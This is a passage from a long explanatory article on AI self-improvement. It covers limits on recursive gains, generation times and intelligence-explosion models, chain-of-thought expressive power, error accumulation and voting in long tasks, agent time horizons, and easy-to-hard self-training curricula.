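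Their own data are consistent with a ceiling but don't establish one. They gave two Claude models four attempts at each of 55 real software bugs and scored each attempt by the share of tests it passed. After the first attempt, the average gain per attempt fell from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for the weaker model, and from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for the stronger one. But the models solved the easier bugs first, which left fewer and harder ones for later attempts, so the gains might have fallen even without a ceiling. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one commit to the next. It fell similarly in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, perhaps because programmers usually make the big changes first and polish afterwards.

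Adding agents didn't easily solve the problem. Picking the best answer from several agents can reach the best agent's ceiling sooner but can't raise it. A vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks. But in a test of 30 agents from one model family, a majority failed on 23 of the 55 bugs, and there was at least one bug on which all 30 failed. Agents from different companies might have fewer failures in common, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not test this.

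### Making the next improvement cheaper

Self-improvement may still be working when its gains shrink, because the later gains may also take much less work. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) measures the work that an improvement takes. A system shows positive recursive gain if it helps build its successor, and the successor then either needs less work for the next improvement of the same size or achieves a bigger one with the same resources.

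Each improvement has to be measured from the level of the system that makes it. Suppose a system at level 10 builds a successor at level 11. The successor starts at 11, so the question is whether it can reach 12 with less work than its predecessor needed to get from 10 to 11.

Suppose the first system needs w₀ steps to make an improvement of some fixed size. Each reduction in that number removes at least one step, and every improvement takes at least one step, so there can be at most w₀ − 1 reductions in a row. If w₀ is five, for example, the number can fall to four, three, two and then one, which is four reductions. The bound applies only while the size of the improvement and the limit on outside information stay the same, so a longer series is possible if the improvements get bigger or the system gets more outside information. If the first improvement takes 10^25 computer operations, the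 bound allows so many reductions that it is no obstacle in practice.

Sunehag gives a small example in which recursive gain occurs. A catalogue lists all sixteen four-bit words in an arbitrary order, and a program has to find 0000. It splits the list by the first bit, splits the group that starts with 0 by the second bit, and so on, keeping the groups it sets aside. It reads 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30 bits in total. The next request is for 1000. The program has already grouped the eight words that start with 1, so it reads only 14 bits. Finding 1100 next takes 6 bits, and then finding 1110 takes 2.

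With the bookkeeping included, the four rounds take 735, 598, 525 and 484 instructions. Each round makes two more words quick to find, so the improvements are the same size, and each saving comes from the index that the previous round built. But the instruction count falls only three times, while the bound would allow 734 reductions. Sunehag also chose the order of the requests so that each search could start from a group the previous one had set aside. In a less convenient order, a round might save nothing.

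A laboratory can release models more often without its models having become more efficient at improving models, because it can replace researchers' work with computing. Suppose one improvement takes 4,000 researcher hours and a million chip hours, and the next comparable one takes 1,000 researcher hours and two million chip hours. If the laboratory can supply 100 researcher hours and 100,000 chip hours a day, the first improvement takes at least 40 days and the second at least 20. Progress may have doubled in speed, but each improvement now needs twice as much computing. Automating the remaining human work wouldn't speed up the next round, because the supply of chip hours is now the limit. For this reason, Sunehag counts human and machine work separately.

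### The time each round takes

Many economic models of self-improvement treat capability as growing continuously, at a rate that depends on its current level. If the rate is proportional to the square of that level, for example, capability rises without limit as a certain date approaches, so its curve has a vertical asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that each round of a real feedback loop takes time, and he calls the length of one round the generation time.

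A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If every round takes a year, a system completes only ten rounds in ten years, and its capability is still finite even if each round squares it. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

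The generation time must also fall quickly enough. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, although it takes 12,367 rounds to reach ten years. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound over the rounds. Bigger gains therefore can't make up for generation times that fall too slowly, but the gains don't have to grow. Adding one unit per round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough.

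Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A system might redesign its scaffold in seconds, but better initial training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Suppose the first generation takes a year, each generation is 10% shorter than the last, and none can take less than a month. Generations reach that minimum after about nine years, and from then on there are twelve a year. If each one doubles capability, capability then grows 4,096-fold every year. That growth would still be alarmingly fast, but it is exponential, with no vertical asymptote. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

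*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) derives a minimum time for reaching a goal in a simulated search. If the goal requires a certain number of confirmed results, every agent needs at least that number multiplied by the time per test, however far ahead it looks. A hundred confirmations at a week each take almost two years. Better judgement can eliminate only unnecessary tests. Outside the simulation, though, a clever researcher might run tests in parallel or find a route that needs fewer of them.

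*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay between an advance in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity. It calls the strength of this feedback "recursive gain", a term Sunehag uses differently. Whether a small advance sets off further ones depends on the strength of the feedback and on how quickly improvements get harder. The delay affects how soon anyone would notice.

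### What a forecast would need

To forecast a real system with any of these models, someone would have to supply a fact that the model takes as given.

| Model | What it counts | What a forecaster would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Attempts | Whether an affordable score favours the programs that lead to the goal |
| Wang and colleagues | Examples | The capacity of everything the system could turn into, and whether its data come from a stable source |
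| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | Gain per round | How far new tools can raise the ceiling of a fixed model |
| Sunehag | Work per improvement | Whether improvements at different levels are the same size |
| Ord | Time per round | How short a round can get, and how much each round will add |

Researchers could measure some of this now. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment, which they have not run, that keeps the model fixed and adds tools in stages, up to tools the agent writes for itself. At each stage, researchers would use pass@k to test whether the agent solves bugs it could not solve before or only solves the same ones sooner. If it solved no new bugs at any stage, their idea that tools extend what the agent can solve would be wrong, at least for those tools. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

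Such reports would be useful, but whether there is a vertical asymptote depends on every later round. Ten halvings of the generation time in a row would not show that an eleventh was possible. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

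## Do long chains of small steps hold up?

Christiano's plan and the complexity results that support it both require a fixed model to do work through many calls that it could not do in one. Many calls can in theory do much more than one, but whether they do in practice depends on how often the steps go wrong. For the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, it also matters who works out what the steps are.

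### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. A model that answers as soon as it has read the question can therefore do only a limited number of calculations in a row, however long the question is.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the question lists a thousand swaps of two cups each. A person can follow the ball by noting its position after every swap. A model that tracked the ball one swap at a time without writing anything would run out of layers. It would need fewer layers if it combined neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on, but a longer list would still need more layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers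 is enough for lists of every length.

A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap avoids this problem. It reads the last position from its own text, so working out the next one takes only a few layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power this adds. The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

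| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as the five cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof of the last result first shows that a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine for each token it writes, using attention to look up what the machine last wrote at any place on its tape. Polynomially many tokens are therefore enough for every problem in P. Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate all those tokens in polynomial time, so the transformer can't solve anything outside P. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a chain of arrows connects two points in a graph. Under standard conjectures, a transformer that answers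 at once can't solve it in general, but one that writes a number of steps proportional to n² can.

So a model can do things in many passes that it can't do in one. But Merrill and Sabharwal chose the weights by hand, for a slightly unusual kind of transformer, and did not show that training would find them. Patel's symbol puzzles give reason to doubt that it would, because training on written-out searches failed even though a short program could solve most of the puzzles. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses the learning question. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem also assumes that the model gets every step right.

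### Errors and votes

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a chain of 1,000 steps with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step increases the length of chain it can complete half the time from about 69 steps to about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that because small gains in accuracy have such large effects, a model's score on short tasks can seem to level off while the length of task it can finish is still growing fast.

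Trying each step several times and taking the majority answer also lowers the error rate. With three independent tries, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance of finishing 1,000 steps then rises to about 74%.

| Tries per step | Chance of a wrong majority | 1,000 steps succeed | 1,000,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | almost never |
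| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | almost never |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | over 99.9% | 71% |

A chain a thousand times longer needs only four more tries per step to succeed about as often. This is encouraging for solving hard problems through many small model calls, but it depends on the tries being independent and the steps being equally hard.

The same average accuracy of 99% could come from a model that is always right on 990 steps out of 1,000 and always wrong on the other ten. Voting would then make no difference, because every try at those ten steps would fail. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, voting among three tries lowers its accuracy on that step to 35%. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a long chain will succeed, because the chain can fail at a single step where the model tends to make the same mistake.

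*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* put voting to the test on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The system made a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each vote on each move, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If a model is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

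1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At 99% accuracy, a lead of three gives a per-step error rate of about one in a million, and a lead of four gives about one in a hundred million. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The system made every move correctly. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were often a sign that the model was confused. Short answers were wrong about one time in a thousand, and answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten.

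But the errors were not fully independent. When the researchers also counted long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than expected by chance. One step took 18 votes. In two sample wrong answers for that step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and so mistook the largest disk there for the top one. Both answers proposed the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate answers. If they had matched, the wrong answer would have been harder to outvote.

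Voting also works much better on single steps than on long stretches. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, the chance of a correct answer would be tiny, and a few tries would rarely include two correct answers. By the paper's formula, the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much. Sinha and colleagues also found that majority voting gave only marginal gains when models had to do many steps before answering.

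### Experiments in which people supplied the steps

The Hanoi result is little evidence about whether a model can work out how to solve a hard problem, because people supplied the method. On each call, the prompt instructed the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is, so the model never had to plan. Yudkowsky's challenge about one-day agents ruled out a similar arrangement, in which each agent carries out one step of a program that somebody else has written. The paper makes the same distinction, between having an insight and executing it, and tests only execution.

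Earlier experiments used people in place of the model. Ought, a research organisation that set out to test Christiano's idea, built one web app that made participants split questions recursively and another that let them choose how to divide the work (Ought, 2018). Its researchers later turned to the more modest goal of splitting the evaluation of someone else's work. In one trial, participants had to tell valid from invalid arguments about film reviews, and each saw only one step of an argument and not the review (Ought, 2020). Judgements were no better than chance when the evaluation covered only the main claim, but were better than chance when it also covered one or two levels of supporting claims.

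So people with very little context can combine their judgements into something useful. But the researchers had prepared the arguments so that they were easy to divide, and one person could presumably have settled most of the questions by reading the review. The trial was a much weaker test than Christiano's example of a textbook on general relativity, where nobody in the group starts with the knowledge the task requires.

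EleutherAI ran a similar test on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with nested arithmetic. The brackets in these problems already show which calculation to do first. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66% of the problems right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With two levels the figures were 39% and 4%, and with three they were 17% and 2%. Working in steps helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell as the nesting got deeper.

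Sinha and colleagues designed a test that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, kept the total right through turn 15 in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have done so in 86% of them.

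The error rate rose during the runs. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more often a model made a mistake on turn 100, even though the researchers scored each turn only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly. Larger models performed better with a long record, but not with one full of mistakes. Errors in a chain like this are correlated in time, since one makes the next more likely.

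The planted errors did not affect models that reason in writing before they answer, and removing the earlier turns from the record helped the models that don't. The Hanoi system also keeps the record short, because each call receives only the current position and the last move. Reasoning in writing also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it, while GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with it, with at least 80% accuracy.

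These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. For any model, though, the task is a good test of reliability but not of depth. A sum can be worked out in any order, or in many parts at once, so it doesn't require a deep chain of calculations the way the cups do.

### Whether failures come early or late

Splitting a long task between fresh model calls can raise or lower the chance of success, even if nothing gets lost in the handover. It helps if the failure rate rises during a run. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in the first hour of a task and 20% in the second. It finishes a two-hour task 72% of the time, but two fresh calls of an hour each would finish it 81% of the time. If the rates are the other way round, a single run still succeeds 72% of the time but two fresh calls only 64%, because each call starts with the hour that has the higher failure rate.

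Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's chance of failing is roughly constant for each minute a task would take a person. He used METR's measurements of how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths. On his model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, since doubling the length squares the chance of success. The longest tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as its half-life, and for 99% they are about one-seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50% at 59 minutes and 80% at 15 minutes, where Ord's model predicts 19. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

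He later changed his mind and concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate probably falls. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this kind of data can't establish that the rate falls, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 90% risk. An agent will complete 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks. The risk is constant within each task, but the average risk falls from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second because most of the hard tasks have already failed by then. Real tasks do differ a great deal. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another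 third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again looks unlikely to help on the tasks it always failed.

Zhao therefore checked individual steps. Qwen3-8B, reasoning in writing, started with a number and two lists. At each step it multiplied its current number by the next entry in one list and added the next entry in the other. Each 24-step problem was also the first half of a 48-step problem, and the model attempted 100 problems of each length eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48.

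The same steps had become harder because they were part of a longer task. Most of the effect came from the longer lists, although these added only 144 tokens to the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the problem had 96 steps, and the longer lists explained about half of that drop. Writing out the reasoning did not protect Qwen3-8B from the effect of length, which qualifies the encouraging result from Sinha and colleagues.

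When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to the level of a short problem. This supports splitting a long chain into a series of short ones, provided a person or verifier can confirm the intermediate results. Otherwise, a new call may start from a wrong value and carry the error forward, even if it makes no mistakes itself.

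Zhao's problems are artificial and include the whole procedure for solving them. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents that chose their own actions failed at a rising rate, and that in one case performance collapsed after as few as sixteen steps. Agents that can notice and repair their mistakes should do better than these results suggest. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers read the records of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

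### When the model has to find the steps

The Hanoi paper includes a small trial in which the model itself splits up the problem. In some calls it proposes ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, with a rule for combining the answers, and in others it votes on the proposals. The process repeats on each part, up to five levels deep. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, outperforming a single call. So a model can sometimes find a useful split. But schoolbooks explain how to break up a multiplication, so the model probably learned the idea in training, and the researchers designed the procedure of proposing and voting.

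METR's measurements cover much harder work. An agent receives a goal and some tools, and must decide what to do and in what order. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR leaves out work that is long only because there is a lot of it, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

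Progress on these tasks has been very fast. In January 2026 a member of METR's staff expected the longest horizon to rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year, and soon wrote a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

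The exact lengths are uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Equal ratios of task length also may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

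Even with these uncertainties, the measurements are strong evidence that models can plan and carry out long pieces of work. That counts against a sceptic who thinks people must always supply the steps. The measurements are weaker evidence for Christiano's side, partly because the rise in the horizon comes from new models. Developers trained each one further, so the trend doesn't show how far a fixed model gets when people call it more often.

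METR's agents also differ from Christiano's copies in that they can usually look back over much of what they have done, and they start with a broad knowledge of programming. Debugging would be hard for Christiano's copies, because each one would have to learn from notes what the others had tried and why it failed. In the Hanoi puzzle, the next call needs only the position of the disks and the last move.

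In a direct test, researchers would give an unfamiliar problem to a model that can't solve it in a single run, without providing a plan. Keeping the model unchanged, they would then compare one long run with many short ones that use the same total computing power.

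## Are the steps between easy and hard small enough?

Splitting a task among many calls to a model does not change the model, but training it on problems it has just solved may let it solve slightly harder ones. How far this process can continue depends on whether there are problems at every difficulty between the first ones and the goal, and on who can find them.

### One more digit at a time

Small steps in difficulty are easy to find in arithmetic, because adding a digit makes a sum slightly harder. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used this to train very small transformers, with 14 million weights, on addition. They wrote every number backwards, so that 58 + 67 = 125 became 85 + 76 = 521. A model writing in that order can work out each digit of the answer from two digits and a carry, as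 a person does on paper.

The model first trained on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. In each later round, it added numbers one digit longer in 50,000 new problems, and the researchers trained it on its unchecked answers along with the earlier data. After 84 rounds it could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it a correct answer for numbers longer than 16 digits. The same method took models from copying strings of 10 digits to copying strings of over 120.

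The loop works because a model trained on sums up to a certain length can usually do slightly longer ones too. This margin grew from round to round, so Lee and colleagues also tried a faster schedule, in which each round included every length at which the model was still more than 99% accurate. The longest sum it could do then grew much faster than one digit a round. If the margin were always 10% of the current length, for example, going from 16 digits to 100 would take about 20 rounds instead of 84. But the researchers chose the lengths by testing the model on sums whose answers they knew, which a system working on unsolved problems couldn't do.

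A 100-digit sum is longer than a 16-digit one but needs no new idea, since the same rule for carrying applies at every digit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that small steps can add up over a long chain, but weak evidence that they can lead to a new method. Lee and colleagues also knew in advance how to make a problem slightly harder, which they list as a limitation because nobody has a comparable measure of difficulty for mathematics in general. Their models answered problems but didn't write any.

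### Errors that carry over

Without checks on the answers, the loop failed on most of the harder tasks. In ordinary addition, where the model has to write the first digit of the answer before working out the carries, its performance collapsed after a few rounds. Wrong answers in one round's training data make the model worse at the next length, so the next round's data contain more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche.

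To test how much error the loop could tolerate, they planted wrong answers in the training data for backwards addition and ran five more rounds. Accuracy held up to a certain level of error, then crashed. The model tolerated more errors when they were planted at round 20 than at round 5. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as missing digits near the end, did more damage than random numbers. Because the models kept training on their own wrong answers, they also got worse at those particular sums over time, but this didn't always stop them from learning longer ones.

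Two filters kept the loop going on harder tasks, and neither needed the correct answers. Wrong answers tended to be too short, so one filter removed any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, the model went from 10-digit to 70-digit ordinary addition with over 98% accuracy. The other filter kept an answer only if at least four of five models, trained from different random starting points, agreed on it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed the vote were right 93% of the time.

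With both filters, models that started with five-digit multiplication could multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. Without a filter, they got only 13.7% of six-digit products right after seven rounds. Voting also took models from mazes with paths of 9 steps to mazes with paths of 30. Voting worked about as well on the mazes as a program that checked whether each move was legal and whether the path ended in the right place.

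This partly answers Yudkowsky, who argued that a network without an outside score can settle on a wrong evaluation and keep it. Here, agreement between models replaced the outside score, but as with any vote, this worked only because the models made different mistakes. The length filter also relied on the researchers' knowledge that longer problems have longer answers.

For multiplication, the loop also depended on the models having learned to write out a partial product for each digit and a running total. A model trained only on questions and final answers did so badly on slightly longer products that its answers were useless as training data. Even with written steps, going directly from five-digit to six-digit factors worked poorly, so the researchers lengthened one factor at a time. Whether the next problem is within reach therefore depends on both the task and how people present it.

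### A guarantee that depends on the starting accuracy

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a loop is guaranteed to improve a model. In each round, the model attempts n questions and trains only on the answers that a verifier marks correct. A better model gets more answers right, so it has more training data for the next round and can improve again.

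Suppose the model's accuracy is x, so that about nx answers survive. The error that comes from learning from a limited number of examples typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number. The next model's error should then be at most some constant divided by √(nx). With allowances for bad luck and for very hard questions, Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability the next model's accuracy is at least

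F(x) = 1 − γ − c_δν / (c√(x − c_δ′ν)), where ν = 1/√n.

The constants have the following meanings:

- γ is the largest share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average. On all the others, its success rate is at least c times the average.
- c_δ is larger if training could produce many different models, or if one wants more confidence in the result.
- c_δ′ν allows for the chance that fewer answers survive than expected.

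After two rounds the guaranteed accuracy is F(F(x)), after three it is F(F(F(x))), and so on.

A simplified version shows how the bound behaves. Let γ be zero, ignore the allowance for bad luck, and suppose the remaining constants combine to 0.2. Then

F(x) = 1 − 0.2/√x.

| Starting accuracy | Bound after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | none | none |
| 5% | 11% | 38% | 68% |
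| 10% | 37% | 67% | 76% |
| 90% | 79% | 77% | 77% |

F(x) equals x at about 4.4% and about 77%. If the bound starts between these values, it rises every round towards 77%, and if it starts above 77%, it falls towards 77%. If it starts below 4.4%, it falls, and after a few rounds the formula gives no usable number.

The number of questions makes a large difference. With four times as many, 0.2 becomes 0.1, and the bound rises from any starting point between about 1% and 89%. With a quarter as many, 0.2 becomes 0.4, and the bound doesn't rise from any starting point.

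The formula gives only a minimum for the model's accuracy. The theorem allows a model that starts at 4% to improve, stay the same or get worse, and it doesn't imply that a model that starts at 90% will get worse. Liu and colleagues write that iterative self-improvement is "inherently bounded", but they prove a ceiling only on the guarantee, and the model itself may do better. The value of 0.2 is only an example, and nobody has measured these constants for a real model.

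The theorem also gives little support to the claim that practice on easy problems leads to hard ones. Questions that the model almost never solves count towards γ, and the guarantee always stays below 1 − γ, so it never covers all of them. A second theorem covers a sequence of increasingly hard levels, but it assumes that a model's accuracies on neighbouring levels stay within fixed ratios of each other, regardless of training. With one of the simulated values, a model that gets 80% on the easiest level must get at least 61% on the next. The theorem thus assumes the disputed point, that progress carries over from one level to the next, and derives how to schedule the training if it does.

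### Tests on word problems

Liu and colleagues then ran three rounds of the loop with six models on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 primary-school word problems.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 27.5% | 30.7% |
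| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 38.6% | 43.8% |

The two models with the lowest starting accuracy were the only ones that didn't improve, as one would expect if a loop needs a minimum of early success. They were also the only two Llama models, so the cause might be specific to Llama. That is less likely because the same two models improved on an easier set of problems. They started at 19% and 37% on that set, and each gained about 17 percentage points, while the largest Qwen model started at 98% and lost about one point.

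The gains on GSM8K were at most about five points, and most of the models that improved gained less in the third round than in the first. In the simplified example, the guaranteed accuracy rises from 10% to 76% in three rounds, so the theory matches the direction of these results but not their size. As predicted, the number of questions mattered. The 8-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600 questions a round but rose to 30.7% with 2,400. Allowing 16 attempts at each of those 2,400 questions raised it to 32.9%.

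They also tested how much to separate the levels, comparing training on an even mixture of easy, medium and hard problems in every round with training mostly on easy ones first, then medium, then hard. In nine of the ten types of problem they report, the best schedule was a compromise that favoured one level in each round but kept some of the others. For sums with several terms, the best compromise beat the even mixture by 17 points, while complete separation beat the even mixture by 11. For finding the nearest whole-number root, complete separation did nearly 7 points worse than the even mixture. They left out types of problem where the levels hardly differed or the schedule made almost no difference, so the benefit across all types is probably smaller.

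### Problems that a model almost never solves

In a common form of training by reward, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and there is nothing to favour. The same is true if every attempt succeeds. With success probability p and G independent attempts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

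1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, and 0.8% for one it solves once in a thousand. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing methods provably fail to learn from problems that a model always fails or always solves.

In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) studied this lower edge with programming problems that a 4-billion-weight model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They trained the model on its own correct solutions and tested it on equally hard problems from two other collections. Its pass@8 on these was 0.9% before training. Training on the correct solutions from four attempts per problem raised it to 1.1%, and using 64 attempts per problem raised it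 to only 1.8%.

They then changed how the model produced its attempts. In one version, the model first drew up a tree of the decisions a solution would involve, chose different paths through it, and wrote a solution for each. With four attempts per problem, it solved 155 of the 1,833 training problems, compared with 42 by ordinary sampling. Training on these solutions raised pass@8 on the other collections to 6.7%. A simpler version, in which the model listed different approaches, raised it to 7.6%. Even training only on the wrong solutions from the tree method gave 5.0%, well above the result of training on correct solutions from ordinary sampling.

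Repeated failure by ordinary sampling doesn't show that a problem is out of reach, since the model may be trying the same approach every time. Even after improving, the model solved these problems less than 2% of the time in a single attempt, and on the hardest tier of problems no kind of training made much difference. It's unclear from the experiment whether the training added an ability or only made the model use one it already had.

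### How much harder the next problem should be

Even among problems that a model can sometimes solve, some are more useful for training than others. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K and repeatedly measured how many of eight attempts at each problem it got right. Training only on problems it got right three to five times gave a test accuracy of 64.5%. Moving gradually from easier problems to ones it got right two to four times gave 65.9%. When they went on to problems it got right one to three times, accuracy dropped to 64.1%.

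All three repetitions of the experiment gave this pattern, but the differences are small. Sorting the problems once at the start and training from easy to hard gave 65.2%, almost as good as measuring the difficulty repeatedly. The model could also already solve most of the GSM8K problems some of the time, so there was no wide gap in difficulty to cross. The study does show that a set of suitable problems goes out of date quickly. Of 270 problems that were of medium difficulty for the model at the start of an ordinary training run, only 56 still were at the end.

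*Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty by comparing models. It ranks models from weakest to strongest and calls a problem transitional at some level if every model at or above that level solves it and every weaker one fails. The chess experiments used a program that can imitate players of different ratings. Training on transitional puzzles from the next level up was almost always the best way to raise the program to that level, and puzzles from much higher levels helped less. In both chess and mathematics, training from lower levels to higher ones worked better than training in random order, which worked better than the reverse order.

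This is the most direct evidence that the right next step is small. But to find the transitional problems, the researchers needed models stronger than the one they were training, or saved copies from an earlier training run that had already reached the higher levels. Neither is available for the strongest model in existence. Inamdar and colleagues also point out that the order of training examples has often made no difference in machine learning, particularly with plentiful, clean data.

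### Steps supplied by a stronger model

If a stronger model can already solve the hard problem, it can help build the steps. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) starts with problems that a student model never solves. Teacher models solve each one and write a set of easier problems that use the same skills. To test a set, the researchers show it to the student with worked solutions and let the student try the original problem again. They keep the set only if the student's success rate goes up, and otherwise ask the teacher for another. This directly tests whether a proposed step leads towards the goal, but it measures what the student can do while it can see the examples, not what it has learned.

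Another way to make a hard problem easier is to reveal part of the solution. *AutoScaffold* (2026) gives a small student model the beginning of a solution and adjusts its length during training. The student failed some problems on every attempt when it was given 25% of the solution. When it was given 45% or 50%, it solved about 55–60% of those problems at least sometimes.

In an experiment in *PIVOT* (2026), however, a student model made little progress when it was given the beginning of a stronger model's solution and trained by reward to complete it. Training improved when the student also learned to imitate the beginning. In many problems the hard part is the opening idea, and a student that always receives that idea gets no training in finding it.

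These methods are useful for bringing a weak model closer to a strong one. They don't help show that a model can surpass every existing model, because each method requires someone or something that has already solved the hard problem.

### Problems that models write for themselves

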